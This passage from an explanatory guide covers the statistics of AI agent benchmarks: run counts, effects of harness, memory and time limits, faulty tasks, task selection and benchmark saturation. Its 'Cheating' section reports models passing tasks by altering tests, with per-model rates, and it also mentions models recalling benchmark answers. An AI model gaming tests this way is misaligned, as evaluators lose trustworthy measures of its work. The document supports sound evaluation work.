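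The attempts in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged about 430,000 tokens, so 2,112 of them would use roughly 900 million. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse different amounts of repeated text. At those prices, 2,112 attempts would cost about $170 to $3,900.

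A team can use fewer attempts by deciding in advance to run each agent five times on the same hardware, for 660 attempts in total. The standard error of the gap on these 66 tasks would then be 3.1 points. That would probably be enough to detect a true gap of 10 points. If the measured gap stays near 5 points, the ranking is still uncertain, and the team has to decide whether a difference of that size justifies another 1,452 attempts.

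## How to rule out the harness, the hardware and faulty tasks

Repeating a test makes its scores less noisy, but it can't correct a fault that affects every run in the same way. Suppose agents A and B are equally good, but A tends to install large software packages, and on 5% of the tasks the test machine has too little memory for them. If A would otherwise have passed those tasks, it scores 5 points lower on average, however often the team runs the test. The gap looks uncertain after a few runs, but it will probably be statistically significant after 16 runs per agent, which is usually enough to detect a 5-point gap on 66 tasks. The team will then conclude that B is the better agent.

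A fault of this kind distorts a comparison only if it affects the two models unequally. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits scores into parts that show why. For model $m$ with harness $h$, the score is

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model is above or below it on average, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is how much better or worse this model does with this harness than those two averages predict, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between runs. If models A and B both use harness $h$, the gap between them is

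$$y_{Ah} - y_{Bh} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Bh}) + \text{noise}$$

If two models use the same harness, the harness effect $\beta_h$ cancels out of the gap between their scores, but the interaction between model and harness doesn't. If they use different harnesses, the difference between the harness effects also remains in the gap. More runs reduce only the noise. The same is true if $h$ is the hardware or the task version.

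### Memory limits

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how much hardware alone can change a score. Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task in a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors. Container software guarantees each container a set amount of these resources and kills it if it reaches a set limit. Anthropic had set both the guarantee and the limit to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run that was going well. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, and the scores didn't match the public leaderboard, whose hosting provider let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

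Anthropic then tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the results for three of them:

| Limit, relative to the recommended amount | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

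Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score barely rose, because most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources must also have helped the agent solve tasks.

One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how a memory limit can favour one AI model over another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory and can succeed under the same limit.

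The experiment shows how far one model's score can move, not how far the gap between two models can move. When Anthropic repeated it with its other models, their scores moved in the same direction but by different amounts. If one tester runs two models on the same machines, only the difference between those amounts affects the gap. If two testers each run one of the models, on machines at opposite extremes, the hardware can change the gap by the full 6 points. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

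Anthropic advises people to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the settings match. That threshold is low for Terminal-Bench, because a single run of its 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. The threshold allows for only 1 to 2 points of sampling error, plus the effect of moderate hardware differences, which moved scores by just under 2 points.

### Time limits

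Time limits can matter more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, and found that more than half ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness and 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the harnesses ran different models.

They also compared the same OpenAI models in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's baseline, Terminus-2. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When the models had up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so Codex had mostly made the models faster rather than more capable.

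The 20-point gap matters because speed is useful, but it doesn't measure how many tasks GPT-5.4 can do only with Codex. A model can also score lower than another simply because it is slower.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The largest harness effects among leading models come from ARC-AGI-3, an agent benchmark of small two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, and leading models at first scored under 1%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

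By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

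OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of losing it. Its score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. This result can't be compared with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored that month on the semi-private games, because the public games were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol.

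ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the same harness may not suit every model equally. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older kind of interface that lacked features Claude's interface had.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write in its notes. The "provider adapter" uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories. Results from the standard harness show how models compare under the same conditions, while results from the provider adapter show how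 well each model does with the support its developer designed for it.

The choice of harness changes both the gaps between models and their order. The standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The results list has no harness labels, but Claude Fable 5.2's score there is far above its standard score, so it presumably comes from a run with the adapter.

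| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score for Fable in November, 79%, which was still ahead of Astra's.)

With the standard harness, the three models are 31 points apart and Fable leads Astra by 11. With the adapter, they are within 2.5 points of one another and Astra leads. Whether ARC-AGI-3 separates the leaders therefore depends on the harness, since the same games are close to saturated with the adapter but spread these models widely with the standard harness. Fable's 11-point lead might matter a lot to someone building a harness that works with every provider, but someone who will use each model with its developer's own software has little reason to care about it.

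The harness can also change how much other settings matter. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort without it. Epoch AI warns that some harnesses on Terminal-Bench set a fixed reasoning effort or adjust it, so testers may not control this setting.

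The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for promoting the 99.9% score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, but the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and summaries when it scored 38.3%, on games that were easier for it. From Sol to Astra, scores rose by about 60 points with these features and by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, without them. That gain is large enough to show up with either harness, but Fable's lead over Astra is not.

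### How much the harness explains

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tests combinations of models and harnesses on many agent benchmarks and estimates the average effect of each model and harness. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. After adjusting for those differences, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart in raw score and the best and worst harnesses were 0.087 apart, so the choice of model mattered about five times as much.

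These figures come from a statistical model with one effect for each AI model and one for each harness, but no interaction between them. If a harness helps one model by 10 points and hurts another by 10, its average effect is zero. That average is reassuring to someone choosing a harness for general use, but the harness still changes the gap between those two models.

The result also depends on which models a study includes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) covers only leading models on SWE-bench Pro. With a standardised harness, six of them scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that harness and Claude Code. This is consistent with the Harbor figures, because a study that includes weak models will find large differences between models. Differences among the leaders can still be smaller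 than the effect of changing the harness. In Anthropic's February comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex trailed the Terminal-Bench leader by 7.9 points or 0.7, depending on the harness.

The same paper describes a search tool that adds 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model's score, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper treats this as an interaction, but a nearly equal gain for all models is mostly a harness effect, which cancels when both models have the tool. The tool can reverse their order only if only one of them has it, or if they were almost exactly tied.

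*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests directly for interactions between model and harness by checking whether four models follow banking conduct rules in five harnesses. The models' average compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's policy. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash showed no significant harness effect. With 156 cases per combination of model and harness, the overall test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for this reversal is only suggestive.

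Evidence is mixed on whether weaker models need more help from the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When an attempt needed 80% of the credit to pass, weaker models' results varied more between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between a model's mean score and its variation. When passing required full credit, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

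### Faulty tasks

Faulty tasks are common even in carefully checked agent benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release and the benchmark's makers had tested it for exploits. They used AI agents to gather evidence about each task, including public complaints and records of past attempts, and to propose repairs. They also ran each task's reference solution to see whether it still passed. Human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

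The defects were of three kinds, and some tasks had more than one:

- In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
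- In 29%, the memory, time or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both the original and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, 95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). The spread hardly changed either. A line fitted to the results has a slope of 1.04, so a 10-point gap on the original became, on average, a 10.4-point gap on the repaired version.

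Five tasks accounted for 63% of all the change on the repaired tasks, with pass rates rising from at most 15% to more than 50%. Agents had been solving these five, but the tests had been rejecting their solutions. Nineteen of the 28 faulty tasks were hard, so weak agents would have failed them anyway, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Some repairs also made tasks stricter by removing credit for wrong solutions.

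The rank correlation supports the leaderboard's overall order, but gives much less support to the order of neighbouring agents. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 corresponds to a root-mean-square move of about 1.6 places, and the largest move was three. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code rose three places, gaining over 7 points more than the fitted line predicts, while GPT-5.4 with Codex gained less than predicted. The gap between the two shifted by roughly 7 points or more. Some of this shift may be chance, since the agents had to attempt the tasks again, but anyone who had chosen between them on the old scores would have good reason to compare them again.

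Other agent benchmarks have had worse faults. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues produced in 2025, sorts faults into problems with task validity and problems with outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the grader passes all successful attempts and no others. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

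Some of the faults raised scores and others lowered them:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Lenient text matching and an unchecked judge model | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
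| OSWorld, Chrome section | Websites had changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Small faults can still change a ranking when many agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that incorrect code passed the tests on only 5.2% of tasks, but that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. How much a ranking changes depends on how close the scores were and whether the faults affect all the agents equally.

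### Cheating

A model cheats when it passes a task's checks without doing the work, for example by altering the tests. Models differ greatly in how often they do this. Across 25 safety-test scenarios in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which the security startup Gray Swan runs, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates may be very different on an ordinary benchmark.

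Cheating that the grader misses can create a gap between models or reverse one. Suppose that model A honestly solves 55% of tasks and model B 50%. On the tasks they can't solve, A cheats 4% of the time and B 40%, and the grader catches half of the attempts. A then scores $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.04 \times 0.5$, or about 56%, and B scores $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.5$, or 60%. The weaker model leads by 4 points, and more runs wouldn't correct this because B would keep cheating at the same rate.

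### Before crediting a gap to the model

Most of these errors leave traces that a tester can look for. The cheap checks come first:

1. Write down the settings behind both scores: the harness and its version, the guaranteed memory and the limit that kills a run, the time limit, the reasoning effort and the version of the benchmark. If one of the scores comes without them, a lead of a few points on a leaderboard is not evidence about the models.
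2. Run a do-nothing agent and the reference solution on every task. The first should fail everywhere and the second should pass. This takes no judgement and finds many of the faults in the Terminal-Bench audit and the checklist, though not tests that reject an unusual but correct solution.
3. Run both models on the same machines over the same period, alternating between them. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it carefully, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model services were busier at some hours. Alternating spreads such effects over both models.
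4. Count the runs that ended in a crash or a timeout, separately for each model. If one model has many more, repeat those runs with more memory or time. A gap that closes was a difference in speed or in appetite for memory.
5. Test both models in at least two harnesses, one neutral and one from each developer. If the same model leads in all of them, the lead probably belongs to the model. If the order changes, the honest result is a ranking of model–harness pairs.
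6. Read the attempts on tasks that only one model passed, looking for faulty tests and for cheating. AI agents can help to choose which tasks to examine, but they can't settle the matter. In the Terminal-Bench audit, only 57% of the tasks that they flagged ended up among the repairs, and they missed 29% of the tasks that needed one.

The last check only requires examining the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. In the earlier example of agents that passed 34 and 31 of 66 tasks, A alone passed 12 and B alone passed 9, so there are 21 such tasks. If three of A's 12 passes turn out to be invalid and all nine of B's are valid, the two agents are tied.

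## How to choose tasks, revise a benchmark and retire it

Even a benchmark with sound grading can't separate models that all pass or all fail its tasks. Its makers therefore have to choose tasks that some current models pass and others fail, change the tasks as models improve, and decide when to retire the benchmark.

### Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty

If all tasks have the same slope, those with a pass rate near 50% provide the most information about ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses this to save money with a mid-range filter, which keeps only the tasks passed by 30% to 70% of the agents that have already run the whole benchmark. New agents then attempt only those tasks. A task with a pass rate of 30% or 70% still provides 84% as much information as one at 50%.

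The saving matters because agent benchmarks are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on nine benchmarks with only one run per agent.

Ndzomga tried the filter on data from that project and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and checked whether the tasks it kept ranked agents in the same order as the full benchmark. To test a change of harness, Ndzomga selected tasks using agents from all harnesses but one, then used those tasks to rank the agents from the harness left out. To test a change of date, Ndzomga selected tasks using earlier submissions and used them to rank later submissions.

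| Benchmark | Work tested | Tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, new harness | Rank correlation, later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | Fixing bugs | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
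| CoreBench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| USACO | Competition programming | 307 | 93 | – | 0.95 |

The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. The remaining tasks preserve rankings much better than scores. The best selection method for each benchmark explained on average 90% of the variation in full scores with a familiar harness, but only 65% with a new one. Ndzomga therefore advises benchmark makers to publish rankings rather than scores from the reduced set.

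These correlations are weaker evidence that the remaining tasks can rank agents of similar ability. The agents tested varied widely, and almost any set of tasks can put a strong agent above a weak one. In the new-harness test, even the best methods put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, and such mistakes are most likely between agents with similar scores. The remaining tasks are also part of the full benchmark, so a lucky run on them raises both scores. On Terminal-Bench, 39 tasks drawn at random did as well on average as the 39 from the filter. The filter was more useful on Online Mind2Web, where it averaged 0.92 across all the tests, while random draws averaged 0.81, with one as low as 0.54.

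The pass rates also have to come from the right agents. Suppose 100 agents attempt a task, and all ten leaders pass it along with 40 of the other 90. The task's pass rate is 50%, so the filter keeps it, but it can't help rank the leaders. Someone who wants to separate the leaders should calculate pass rates from the leaders alone, which leaves few agents to calculate them from.

### How 200 office tasks divide

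For the same reason, a breakdown of tasks can look better than it is. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on OfficeEval, a set of 200 Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a Chinese national computing exam. In the main test, each model wrote a document-editing program in a single response and earned partial credit for each requirement it met.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
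| All seven models scored above zero | 67 |
| No model scored above zero | 1 |
| Some models scored above zero and others did not | 132 |

Lv and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks are useful for distinguishing models. But the weakest model, Grok-4.1-fast, scored zero on 126 of the 132 tasks in the last row. Thirty-four of these tasks mainly separate strong models from weak ones, because on each of them one of the two best models scored over 50% while the three weakest all scored zero.

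The two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 36.6% and 36.2%, and a paired test found no significant difference. On at most 39 tasks, one of them scored zero and the other did not. The 67 tasks that every model partly solved may be more useful for separating this pair, because one model can earn 80 points on a task where the other earns 20. For tasks with partial credit, the size of the score difference is more useful than which model scored zero.

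The same tasks separated the models much more clearly when the models worked as agents, each in its developer's own harness and with no limit on turns. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%. So a breakdown made in one setup may not hold in another.

### What can go wrong with selection

Makers who want a hard benchmark often keep the tasks that today's models fail, but this can push scores on the new benchmark close to zero. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks, most agents failed everything, and the average rank correlation with the full benchmark fell to 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the mid-range filter. Tasks that every model fails are also more likely to be faulty, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

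Selecting on failure can even create a gap between equal models. Suppose that models A and B both pass half of 200 candidate tasks 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. The makers run A once and keep the roughly 100 tasks it fails, of which about 80 are hard and 20 are easy. If they reuse those results, A scores 0% on the new benchmark. B should score

$$\frac{80 \times 0.2 + 20 \times 0.8}{100} = 32\%$$

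The models are equally good but appear 32 points apart. Running A again removes the gap, because A should then score 32% too. But a second run wouldn't help if A always failed the same tasks and B always failed different ones. In that case, the makers have to select tasks using several models, preferably ones they won't rank afterwards.

Selecting tasks with only a few models also causes errors. If ten agents attempt a task once each, and agents of that kind pass it 80% of the time, there is about a one-in-three chance that seven or fewer pass, which would put the task in the 30–70% band by luck. Ndzomga suggests that five to ten agents are enough for a first estimate, and about fifteen for a stable selection.

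A more sophisticated selection method can produce worse rankings. Ndzomga also tried one that repeatedly added the task that most improved the prediction of past agents' scores. It fitted those agents too closely, and on Online Mind2Web its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.61 with the full benchmark's. The mid-range filter needs enough tasks in its band, and on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only 4 of the 65 tasks fell within it. Ndzomga recommends widening the band if it holds fewer than 10% of the tasks, first to 25–75% and then to 15–85%.

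### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench shows how makers revise an agent benchmark. Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. For version 4.0, released in August, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks and added none, leaving 66. The team removed only two of the eight for saturation. Models refused to do another two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also fixed 19 tasks (Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by one of the benchmark's supporters, counts 20).

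In the update, the team also recalibrated the tasks' memory, processors and time limits, using the method from Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then looked for a reasonable setting that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

Dropping tasks that every agent solves makes the gaps between scores look wider without adding evidence that the agents differ. If agent A passes 45 of 74 tasks and agent B passes 40, dropping eight tasks that both passed widens the gap from 6.8 to 7.6 percentage points, though A still passes just five more tasks than B.

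| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 of 74 (60.8%) | 37 of 66 (56.1%) |
| Agent B | 40 of 74 (54.1%) | 32 of 66 (48.5%) |
| Lead in tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Lead in points | 6.8 | 7.6 |

Dropping the eight tasks doesn't change how many tasks A alone or B alone passed. If those counts are 13 and 8, the paired test gives the same result before and after, which is that equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. Dropping the tasks does make each run about 11% cheaper if they cost as much as the others, and the makers could spend the savings on tasks that only some agents pass.

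The actual revision did more than remove eight tasks. Published scores on both versions exist for three models. The last column of the table shows the highest score each could have reached on 4.0 if the team had only removed those tasks, assuming the model had failed all eight.

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Most that removal alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | 47.9% |
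| Claude Fable 5 | 34.1% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Both Claude models gained at least 6 points more than removal can explain, so the repairs, the extra resources or random variation between runs must account for the rest. Fable 5 was half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.0 but led by 7.2 points on 4.0. The longer time limit is a plausible cause, because most failed attempts with Claude Code on an earlier version had ended in timeouts, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

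Version 4.0 separates strong models from weak ones but doesn't clearly separate the best. Snorkel AI lists 23 models with scores from 11.2% to 64.8%, and the top five are within 6.9 points of one another. The leaderboard's margins of error, about 3 points either way for most of these five, include only variation between runs. With five attempts per task and tasks like those in the earlier 66-task example, the full standard error of a difference would be about 6 points. Even the best model on this leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from late September, fails more than a third of its attempts. This looks more like stagnation than the saturation that Kan and colleagues report.

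### Agent benchmarks wear out too

SWE-bench Verified was created to fix the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, because some of its tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. The new benchmark became a standard part of model announcements, but progress on it later slowed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

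To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% (about 82 of them). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the instructions. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if its function has any other name. Other tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

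If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involved the Django software, and the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details about that parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

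In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The replacement soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken and the other 482 to be sound. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only about 69. The model must therefore also have passed some tasks with other faults, either by guessing the hidden requirement or because it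 had memorized it.

Sound tasks don't prevent saturation either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The number of steps completed also separated the models. AISI reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

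AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an infrastructure fault. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

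Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra as clearly as a test can, but it can't rank the two Astra models by success rate. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 76% to 100%, and for 11 in 11 it is almost the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out only ten weeks apart, so the range went from floor to ceiling within one generation of OpenAI's models. AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) relays in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. (ARC-AGI-3 took about eight months to go from scores under 1% to near saturation with the most favourable harness.)

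An attack on one network is a single task, however long it takes. It measures models well if their ability is close to its difficulty, but provides hardly any information about the rest. This may be enough for a safety team, since a success shows that a model can do something dangerous. AISI could still compare the models that succeed by the time or money each one needs.

### Ways to restore separation

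Makers can give a benchmark more room for scores to improve by selecting a harder part of it, writing new questions, raising the standard for success or changing the scale. Each choice affects comparisons with older scores differently.

#### Harder or cleaner subsets

The simplest remedy is to score models only on the most useful questions. Humanity's Last Exam now has an official refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* used a similar idea for a coding benchmark, with nested sets of 50, 100 and 150 tasks. The smaller sets are harder.

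A subset can't contain more evidence than the full test unless the omitted questions added noise, for example because their answer keys were wrong. Cutting a test from 150 tasks to 50 also makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large at the same score.

A benchmark's makers can recalculate all the old averages without rerunning any models if the questions are unchanged and someone has kept each model's result on every question. If they have reworded questions, they need to rerun the older models on those questions. Either way, 68% on HLE-Diamond is not comparable with a score on the full exam.

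#### New questions

New questions reduce the advantage a model gets from having seen the old ones. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates, rotating hidden subsets and questions written specifically to defeat current models. Updating alone doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will separate models, though. LiveBench updates its questions regularly and still had the highest saturation index of the five examples discussed earlier.

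New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the two sets of scores need a link. One way is to run an older model on both. Suppose that it scored 60% on the old questions and scores 45% on the new ones. In log-odds, the new questions are harder by

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = 0.61$$

A newer model that scores 65% on the new questions has log-odds of 0.62 there. Adding 0.61 gives 1.23, or about 77% on the old questions. This assumes that both sets have the same slope and measure the same ability. A single older model may happen to do unusually well on one of the sets, so the makers should use several older models.

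#### A professional standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades solutions in the FrontierCode benchmark on whether a software project's maintainers would accept them. A solution has to pass tests, fit the style of the existing code and avoid unnecessary edits. Each task has some criteria that block acceptance, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted total.

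FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, is stricter. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition published six models' scores on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
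| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The spread grew from 7.6 to 21.6 points. If both versions had 150 tasks, it would have grown from about 1.3 standard errors to 4.0. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the scores on version 1.1 were already near 50%, where gaps in points are widest for a given gap in log-odds. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder also tripled in log-odds, from 0.30 to 0.96, though the calculation is rough because these scores include partial credit. The new version must therefore have a steeper slope or measure something different. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which suggests that at least part of the change is in what the benchmark measures.

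A professional standard gives a score a practical meaning that an ordinary pass rate may not have. But Cognition changed both the standard and the tasks between versions, so Claude Opus 5.5's drop from 54.6% to 45.5% doesn't mean that the model got worse. Six models have scores on both versions, which allows some comparison, but their ranking changed, so no single formula can convert one score into the other. Replacing this kind of benchmark also takes a lot of work. Developers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first version, or at least 6,000 hours for all 150.

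#### Time horizons

METR avoids a maximum score by reporting the length of task that a model completes half the time. It records how long people take on each task and fits a curve to the model's results. If $H$ is the horizon and $t$ is the time a person needs, the chance of success $P$ follows

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At $t = H$, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

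The horizon has no upper limit in theory, but its estimate becomes unreliable when a model passes nearly all the tasks. If the longest tasks in the test take people eight hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, a model that passes 80% of those tasks has an estimated horizon of about 32 hours, and one that passes 90% has a horizon of about 70 hours. With 30 such tasks, the standard error of the first model's pass rate is 7 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two. To do so, it needs tasks that take people several days.

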